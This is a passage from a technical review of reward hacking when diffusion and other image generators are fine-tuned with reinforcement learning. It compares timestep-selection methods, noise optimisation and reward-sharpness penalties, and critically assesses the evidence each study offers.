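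PAST also shows that an intermediate reward can itself be over-optimised. Without the drift penalty, excessive exploration could make training collapse. The reward favours leaving the noise quickly, which isn't in itself a sign of quality, and hacked models in the GRPO-Guard study already settled on a layout too soon. Yan's team reports more diversity with PAST, so the drift penalty may limit this problem.

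### Sparing the early steps

SRPO discounts the late steps, whereas earlier work points to problems at the early ones. In DDPO runs, Barceló, Alcázar and Tobar (2024), in *Avoiding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models Fine-Tuned with Reinforcement Learning*, found that reward training took effect from the early steps but brought instability and mode collapse, where the images become nearly identical. They attribute the collapse to over-optimisation at those steps.

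Part of their evidence is a switching test like the ones by Clark's and Li's teams. They used a small model that generates faces without a prompt, in 40 steps. The fine-tuned model started each image, and the original model took over at one of six points. In all three tasks, most of the difference from the original images arose early, and handing over as late as the midpoint changed little. The test used 15 images per task. It measured how much the images changed, so it can't distinguish useful changes from harmful ones.

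Hierarchical Reward Fine-tuning (HRF) trains with a sliding window. It takes a clean image, adds noise up to a chosen step, denoises it several times from there, and applies DDPO only to the steps after that point. The starting point moves among three windows, for example steps 8–12, 18–22 and 28–32, where step 0 is the noisiest. A variant called HRF-D searches for the starting step with the largest reward gain, minus a penalty for deviating from the original image. HRF never trains the first few steps. It trains the last steps in every update because the window sets only where training begins, whereas AdaScope skips about 18 late steps.

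The table below shows two of the tasks, the aesthetic score and incompressibility, which rewards large JPEG files. The Vendi score, computed here from CLIP features, estimates how many distinct kinds of image a set contains.

| Measure | Original model | DDPO | HRF | HRF-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic score (trained) | 5.11 | 5.55 | 5.18 | 5.41 |
| Vendi score after aesthetic training | 10.34 | 4.55 | 9.89 | 9.59 |
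| Incompressibility (trained) | 17.26 | 21.59 | 23.81 | 38.77 |
| Vendi score after incompressibility training | 10.34 | 8.63 | 9.84 | 10.30 |

On the aesthetic task, HRF kept nearly all of its diversity but achieved only 16% of DDPO's reward gain, so it may simply have learned little. Barceló and colleagues write that the two reached similar rewards, but their own numbers don't support this. HRF-D offers better evidence, with 68% of DDPO's reward gain and 13% of its diversity loss. On the incompressibility task, HRF-D had by far the highest reward and lost almost no diversity, so undertraining can't explain the small loss.

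Even so, HRF-D differs from DDPO in more than the steps it trains. On the aesthetic task, its learning rate was 30 times higher, and its rule for choosing the starting step includes a diversity term. The team notes that HRF-D's images look very different from the original model's. It reports no human ratings or held-out rewards, so the images could be varied and have huge files but still be poor.

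Hu and colleagues also delay training on the early steps, in a method called B2-DiffuRL. It first trains on only the last part of sampling, then gradually extends backwards until it includes every step. This is the reverse of MixGRPO's schedule, which begins with the earliest steps. Training the late steps first is meant to make the final score a better measure of what the early steps did. The method also generates several endings from the same noisy picture and trains only on the best and the worst. These two share a layout and a style, so the difference in their scores can't reward a feature that every ending has, such as a cartoon look.

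On Stable Diffusion 1.4, trained on CLIPScore with prompts such as "a bear washing dishes", the Inception Score fell from 1.318 to 1.289 with DDPO. Adding only the backward schedule raised it to 1.293, and adding branching as well raised it to 1.313. The schedule alone recovered about a seventh of the lost diversity with CLIPScore as the reward and about half with BERTScore, while branching helped under both. B2-DiffuRL also scored higher than DDPO on the reward it was trained on after the same number of images, so its smaller loss of diversity isn't a result of learning less.

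HRF, B2-DiffuRL and AdaScope all reduce or postpone training on the noisiest steps, and all report more diverse images. This agrees with the switching tests, in which variety disappeared early. The interval experiment by Shen and colleagues only appears to conflict with these results, because its annotators did not judge variety. Even with less or later training on the noisiest steps, fine-tuning may damage texture, and the diversity scores in these papers wouldn't show it.

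### Equal reward, unequal evidence of quality

Most of these studies come closer to comparing models at the same proxy reward than the work on backpropagation does.

| Method | Steps that receive the preference reward | Basis of the main hacking comparison | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaScope | About 5 to 32 of 50 | Equal PickScore or aesthetic score | Ratings on five criteria |
| SGPO | Middle stage | Aesthetic score near 6 | Win rates against four models |
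| PAST | Until the episode ends, about 31 of 50 | Aesthetic score near 6.5 | Ratings on five criteria |
| HRF | From a chosen step to the end | Unequal rewards | None |
| B2-DiffuRL | Last steps first, then all | Equal number of scored images | Best match to the prompt |

Comparing methods at the same proxy reward can considerably shrink the differences between them. When PAST and DDPO both had an aesthetic score of 6.5 and both sampled all their steps, PickScore was 21.84 for PAST against 21.72 for DDPO, ImageReward was 1.01 against 1.00, and LPIPS was 0.587 against 0.579. PAST reached that aesthetic score faster, but its images were barely better by these measures.

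The gold scores are weaker evidence than the measures of diversity and drift. Most gold scores come from other reward models, which missed the hacking in the human study by Shen and colleagues. The diversity and drift measures don't depend on a preference model and show the largest gains, but a model that doesn't change at all would score perfectly on both.

None of the papers states that the models in its human comparison had equal proxy scores. SGPO's raters preferred it to the original FLUX and SDXL, to FLUX after Flow-GRPO and to SDXL after DDPO. In Hu's study, 80 people picked the image that best fitted the prompt, and they chose B2-DiffuRL's in 69% to 90% of cases, depending on the type of prompt. This tests what CLIPScore is supposed to measure and would miss a loss of realism or variety. A human study of hacking would have to show people images from models with the same PickScore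 and ask about quality directly.

### Fewer updates or better-placed updates?

Even when models are compared at equal reward, a method that skips timesteps makes fewer updates, so its weights may drift less regardless of which timesteps it skips.

AdaScope reached a PickScore of 22 with about 37% as many step-updates as DDPO. DDPO took 13.2 hours at 4.55 minutes per batch, or about 174 batches of 50 trained steps (roughly 8,700 step-updates), while AdaScope took about 122 batches of 26.5 steps (roughly 3,200). This is good evidence that the skipped steps contributed little to the reward. It doesn't show that they caused the hacking, because making 63% fewer updates could have preserved diversity regardless of which timesteps were trained. The GRPO-Guard result is similarly confounded, because its equalised gradients came with a lower learning rate and much more clipping.

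*iADD* (October 2026) argues that training only a few steps is a strong regulariser in itself, and that this helps explain why an earlier method did well by training only late steps. It concludes that early steps should be trained, "contrary to the conclusions of previous works", because a change made early passes through more of the sampling process and has more influence on the final picture. The method starts with a few steps and adds others as training goes on.

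Training on fewer timesteps doesn't reduce the number of weights that can move, because all the steps share one LoRA. This weakens the argument that using fewer steps regularises training by giving the optimiser less freedom, which depends on different steps controlling separate frequency bands. Training on fewer steps may still reduce how far the weights move, which is a simpler explanation for any regularising effect and easier to measure.

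A control run that trained on the same number of randomly chosen steps would settle this. AdaScope's ablation tests only windows in the middle of sampling. The closest method to a random baseline is Flow-GRPO-Fast, which trains on short random segments of an otherwise deterministic sampling path. AdaScope outperformed it on Stable Diffusion 3.5 with PickScore and text rendering as rewards, but the two methods differ in more than which steps they train on, and the supplement doesn't report held-out quality for that comparison.

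The best placement may also depend on the reward. When Barceló and colleagues moved HRF's windows, the aesthetic score did better with less noisy starting points, and both compression rewards did better with noisier ones. *ReCAST* (September 2026) applies this idea to training with several rewards at once. It gives each reward its own weights across the steps, arguing that each measures a property that becomes visible at a different point in denoising. On this view, a single start and stop rule is at best a compromise between rewards. A reward for correct object counts would belong in the early steps, and one for sharpness in the late steps, where AdaScope stops training.

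*DeFlowCritic* (November 2026) keeps the timesteps unchanged but changes the reward each one receives. It deterministically continues each noisy latent to a fixed noise level, scores it there with a reward model that takes latents as input, and compares the scores within the group at each step. The score measures how good the latent is rather than how much the step improved it, so a late step still gets credit for a good layout that earlier steps produced.

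Passaro and colleagues used a stopping rule that these timestep studies could borrow. For most of the competing methods they retrained, they evaluated the first checkpoint where the test reward reached 0.95. They used 0.94 for one method whose score jumped past the target. A timestep experiment with that rule would train separate runs on the same number of early, middle, late or randomly chosen steps, record how far the weights moved in each run, and have people judge detail and variety. If the random steps did as well as the middle ones, the benefit would come from training less.

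## Can hacking occur without a favoured timestep?

The studies so far all choose among denoising steps, so they can't show whether hacking requires that choice. Researchers have also seen hacking in a generator with no denoising steps, in one trained through a single step, and in one whose weights stayed frozen. These cases support a rival view, that hacking comes from what training optimises for and that timesteps only affect the form it takes. The view has two versions. Clark's team blame deficiencies in the reward models. Jena and colleagues blame the objective, arguing that maximising an expected score removes variety whatever the reward.

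### A generator that never denoises

Hong and colleagues ran their reward-hacking experiments on Janus-Pro, which generates an image as a sequence of discrete tokens, much as a language model generates text. They trained it with reinforcement learning, using as rewards HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, and ORM, a multimodal language model fine-tuned to judge how well an image matches its prompt.

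Training with HPS led to vivid, oversaturated pictures with fewer correct objects, and that run's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 training steps. Grounding DINO and ORM led to plain scenes built around the requested objects, with lower aesthetic and preference scores. Every reward, as well as a combination of HPS and Grounding DINO, also led to distorted objects and duplicated limbs.

Optimizing for a reward can produce oversaturation and missing backgrounds without any denoising steps, since both faults appear in Janus-Pro, which has none. Both are also typical of hacked diffusion models, but their presence there is not enough to attribute oversaturation to late steps or missing backgrounds to early ones.

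Hong's team then changed only the reward. They wrote a prompt that makes a vision-language model estimate whether a picture is free of artifacts, refined the prompt automatically on about 200 labelled pictures, and added the model's score to the training reward. On the WISE benchmark, the realism score rose from 0.452 to 0.576 for HPS training and from 0.410 to 0.555 for Grounding DINO. But the original model scored 0.355, so by this measure even the models with visible artifacts had improved, which makes the benchmark weak evidence about how much damage the original rewards did.

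### A generator trained through one step

SANA-Sprint is a distilled model that can generate an image from pure noise in one step. Training through that step can't favour early or late steps, because it is both the first and the last. In *Noise Hypernetworks*, Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a LoRA for SANA-Sprint this way on a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2.1, PickScore and CLIPScore, then tested it with one, two and four sampling steps.

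For comparison, they froze the generator and trained a small network f that shifts the starting noise z before the generator g receives it. Its loss is

½·|f(z)|² − r(g(z + f(z)))

where r is the reward, and the first term discourages large shifts. The shift costs one extra network call per picture.

| Sampling steps | GenEval, unchanged model | GenEval, LoRA trained on the rewards | GenEval, frozen model with shifted noise |
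|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.77 |

GenEval was not among the training rewards, so the drop in the third column fits reward hacking. The team also shows images with drastic artifacts, which they say contribute heavily to the reward, but they don't report the LoRA's rewards. The LoRA had the same learning rate as the noise network and no penalty on drift, so it may simply have been trained too hard.

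The damage grew with the number of sampling steps, from 0.03 at one step to 0.11 at four, even though no choice of steps had caused it. With four steps, the LoRA also runs at lower noise levels, where it received no training, and its changes can add up. Reducing the size of the LoRA didn't help either. At rank 8, the smallest tested, GenEval fell to 0.59 with one sampling step, compared with 0.67 at rank 128.

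A second experiment used a reward with no learned model, the red channel minus the average of green and blue. Eyring's team had to use a learning rate ten times lower for the LoRA than for the noise network, because otherwise the model produced pure red images after a few updates. The formula measures redness without error, so the failure came from maximising it without limiting how far the images could change.

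### Hacking with frozen weights

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) studied hacking with the generator's weights fixed. They used Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which generates a picture, follows the reward gradient back to the random noise, adjusts the noise and repeats. They ran 50 rounds per picture, with 100 sampling steps in each.

Zhai's team formulates the problem as a search over the starting noise alone, but in the experiments both DNO and their own method also adjust the noise that the stochastic sampler adds at every step. Neither method changes the model's weights, so this case rules out explanations that depend on weight changes, such as uneven updates or a LoRA that spreads a late gradient to early steps. The noise at some steps could still matter more than at others, and testing that would require adjusting the noise at only some steps.

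On Stable Diffusion 1.5, DNO raised the average aesthetic score from 5.37 to 9.04. For the prompt "generate an image of a fly", it produced a high-scoring picture with no fly in it. When GPT-4o compared DNO's pictures with the unchanged model's, it chose DNO's only 42% of the time. With darkness as the reward, DNO produced almost completely black pictures.

MIRA adds a penalty meant to keep the pictures close to what the model would produce from the original noise. CMMD, a measure of distance from the unchanged model's pictures, was 0.063 for MIRA and 0.281 for DNO. In a study with 100 participants, people preferred MIRA to DNO in 80.3% of comparisons. But MIRA raised the aesthetic score to only 5.65, a gain about 8% as large as DNO's. Generating 50 pictures and keeping the best gave 6.11 in about a third of the time. MIRA may avoid hacking mostly because it optimises very little.

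The penalty is also questionable as a measure of drift. It sums the squares of the model's scores (its estimates of the direction towards likelier pictures) under the original noise and subtracts the same sum under the adjusted noise. This difference keeps falling as the second sum grows, whereas a measure of drift should be lowest when the two runs match. The CMMD result is better evidence that MIRA's pictures stayed close to the original model's.

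Zhai and colleagues argue that limiting changes to the noise can't prevent hacking, because a tiny change in the noise can produce a very different picture. Eyring and colleagues rely on such a limit, but the two positions are compatible. Eyring's guarantee is that if the whole distribution of shifted noise stays close to the original noise distribution, the distribution of pictures must stay at least as close to the original picture distribution. This doesn't cover a search that tunes the noise for one picture at a time.

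### Rewards with steep gradients

*Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* treats hacking as a form of adversarial attack. An image classifier can change its answer when someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. Reward models may be at fault because they have similar weak points, where a tiny change in the picture raises the score a lot. Backpropagation would lead the generator straight to them.

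The paper measures this weakness as sharpness, the largest drop in the score within a small distance ρ of a picture. During fine-tuning of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2, sharpness correlated negatively with PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). These correlations don't show that sharpness causes hacking, since anything that rises steadily during training would correlate negatively with a falling score.

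Their method, RSA-FT, trains on the worst score in the neighbourhood instead of the score of the picture itself. Suppose two pictures both score 0.32, but the first drops to 0.27 after a small change and the second only to 0.31. Ordinary training treats them as equal, while RSA-FT prefers the second. Searching the whole neighbourhood would be slow, so the program moves the picture x one step in the direction that lowers the score fastest:

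r(x − ρ·∇r/|∇r|) ≈ r(x) − ρ·|∇r|

The right-hand side is the ordinary reward minus a penalty on its steepness. RSA-FT also shifts the generator's weights slightly in the direction that lowers the reward, then computes the training gradient with both shifts in place. The reward model needs no retraining.

The developers added RSA-FT to four methods that train different denoising steps. All four trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2. The table gives scores on the DrawBench prompts without and with RSA-FT.

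| Method | Steps that supply the gradient | HPSv2.1 (trained) | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | – | 24.02 | 21.02 | −0.147 |
| DRaFT-LV | The last one | 25.59 → 26.67 | 20.96 → 21.12 | −0.062 → 0.035 |
| ReFL | One random late step | 31.08 → 31.67 | 21.57 → 21.70 | 0.536 → 0.671 |
| AlignProp | A random number of the last steps | 25.12 → 29.59 | 20.98 → 21.51 | −0.033 → 0.268 |
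| DRTune | A few, spread over all steps | 30.63 → 31.16 | 21.34 → 21.52 | 0.477 → 0.540 |

Similar gains from RSA-FT across all four methods would count against a purely step-based cause. Three methods did gain similar amounts, with PickScore rising by 0.13 to 0.18, even though DRaFT-LV and ReFL train only late steps and DRTune trains steps throughout sampling. AlignProp gained three to four times as much. The gap was wider on the HPD prompts, where HPSv2.1 rose by 7.09 for AlignProp and by 0.64 to 1.41 for the others. Without RSA-FT, AlignProp had barely improved on the unchanged model, so it probably had the most room left for ordinary learning.

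The trained reward also rose in every row, so the table is a poor test of hacking. RSA-FT could be helping the methods optimise better, which would raise the held-out scores along with the trained reward. ReFL and DRTune already beat the unchanged model on both held-out scores, so those scores showed no sign of hacking for RSA-FT to remove. DRaFT-LV and AlignProp scored slightly lower on PickScore but higher on ImageReward.

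The Stable Diffusion 3 results match the prediction more closely. On the HPD prompts, ReFL and DRTune raised HPSv2.1 from 30.48 to 31.22 and 31.31, while PickScore fell from 22.40 to 22.37 and 22.33. With RSA-FT, PickScore returned to 22.41 for both. The two methods have very different step coverage, yet both showed a small drop in PickScore and recovered with RSA-FT. However, the differences are tiny and the paper gives no error bars for them. In a separate study, 17 raters preferred the appearance of the RSA-FT images in 57% to 65% of comparisons on SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3, though the developers call the study too small for firm conclusions.

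### Must maximising a reward destroy variety?

Jena and colleagues prove that reward hacking is inevitable when training maximises only the expected reward. The expected reward is the average score of all possible pictures, weighted by the probability that the model draws each one. It can't exceed the highest score, and it reaches that score only if the model draws only top-scoring pictures. If a single picture has the highest score for a prompt, the model that maximises expected reward draws that picture every time.

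The proof doesn't depend on the training method or the type of reward. It also explains why dropout in the reward model didn't help Clark's team. Averaging over the randomly disabled parts gives another fixed reward, which has its own top-scoring picture.

The result rests on several assumptions:

- The model can represent any distribution of pictures. A LoRA on a fixed generator can't, although Jena's team still saw severe collapse with LoRAs.
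- Training runs until it reaches the exact maximum. In practice, developers stop much earlier.
- The reward scores one picture at a time. A bonus for differences between pictures, which Clark's team tried, breaks this assumption.
- No penalty ties the model to the original one.
- The maximum isn't flat. If many pictures share the top score, the model can spread its probability over them in any proportion.

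Removing the penalty assumption changes the answer completely. With a KL penalty of strength α, the best distribution, as Eyring and colleagues derive it, is

p(x) ∝ p_original(x)·exp(r(x)/α)

Suppose the original model draws two pictures equally often, and they score 0.32 and 0.30. With a penalty weight of α = 0.02, the tuned model should draw the higher-scoring one 73% of the time. At α = 0.002, that should rise to more than 99.99%, and with no penalty, to 100%. Collapse is therefore the extreme result of lowering α, which the developer sets.

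The flat-maximum assumption fails for many rule-based rewards. GenEval gives full marks to any image that passes its object checks, so a model could score perfectly and still produce varied images. Yet diversity fell quickly when Passaro's team trained on GenEval. The theorem can't explain that loss, so the way training reaches a high score must be part of the cause.

The theorem is also limited to variety, and doesn't predict that the surviving picture will be bad. With a perfect reward model, that picture would be the best one for the prompt. Extra limbs and smeared textures still require a reward model that scores them too highly. Jena and colleagues write that hacking "is not due to deficiencies in existing rewards", which holds for lost variety under their assumptions but not for lost quality. Their experiments don't test whether the choice of timestep matters, because they trained every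 model through the last step only.

### What the choice of steps can still decide

Timesteps matter even when the reward is hackable, because every reward model has several flaws and training can exploit only those its timesteps can affect. In Wu's comparison, late-step methods barely reduced the symmetry loss in two hours, while DRTune nearly eliminated it. Symmetry is a harmless target, but a flawed layout reward should behave the same way, with early-step training exploiting the flaw much faster than late-step training.

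Models may exploit the steep directions that RSA-FT penalises mainly through the late steps, because adversarial changes to a picture are usually small and finely detailed, and the late steps control fine detail. If so, the sharpness explanation and the late-step explanation describe the same exploit, the first in terms of the reward and the second in terms of the sampler. Adding RSA-FT to a model trained only on early steps and to one trained only on late steps would test this, because it should help the late-step model far more. The similar gains of ReFL and DRTune are weak evidence against the idea, though DRTune also trains some late steps.

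Speed matters because developers stop training long before reaching any theoretical optimum. Two models that would eventually collapse to the same result can look very different after 500 updates, as can the images DNO produces with different numbers of sampling steps. DNO's aesthetic score rose as Zhai's team added steps, since each step adds more noise for DNO to adjust.

The experiments by Shen's team fit this mixed account, because people's ratings shifted both when only the steps changed and when only the reward changed. The two tests used different rating questions, so they can't show which change had the larger effect. Training on several rewards, each with early, late and all steps, would show whether oversaturation and missing backgrounds depend on the reward, as they did in Janus-Pro, or on the steps.
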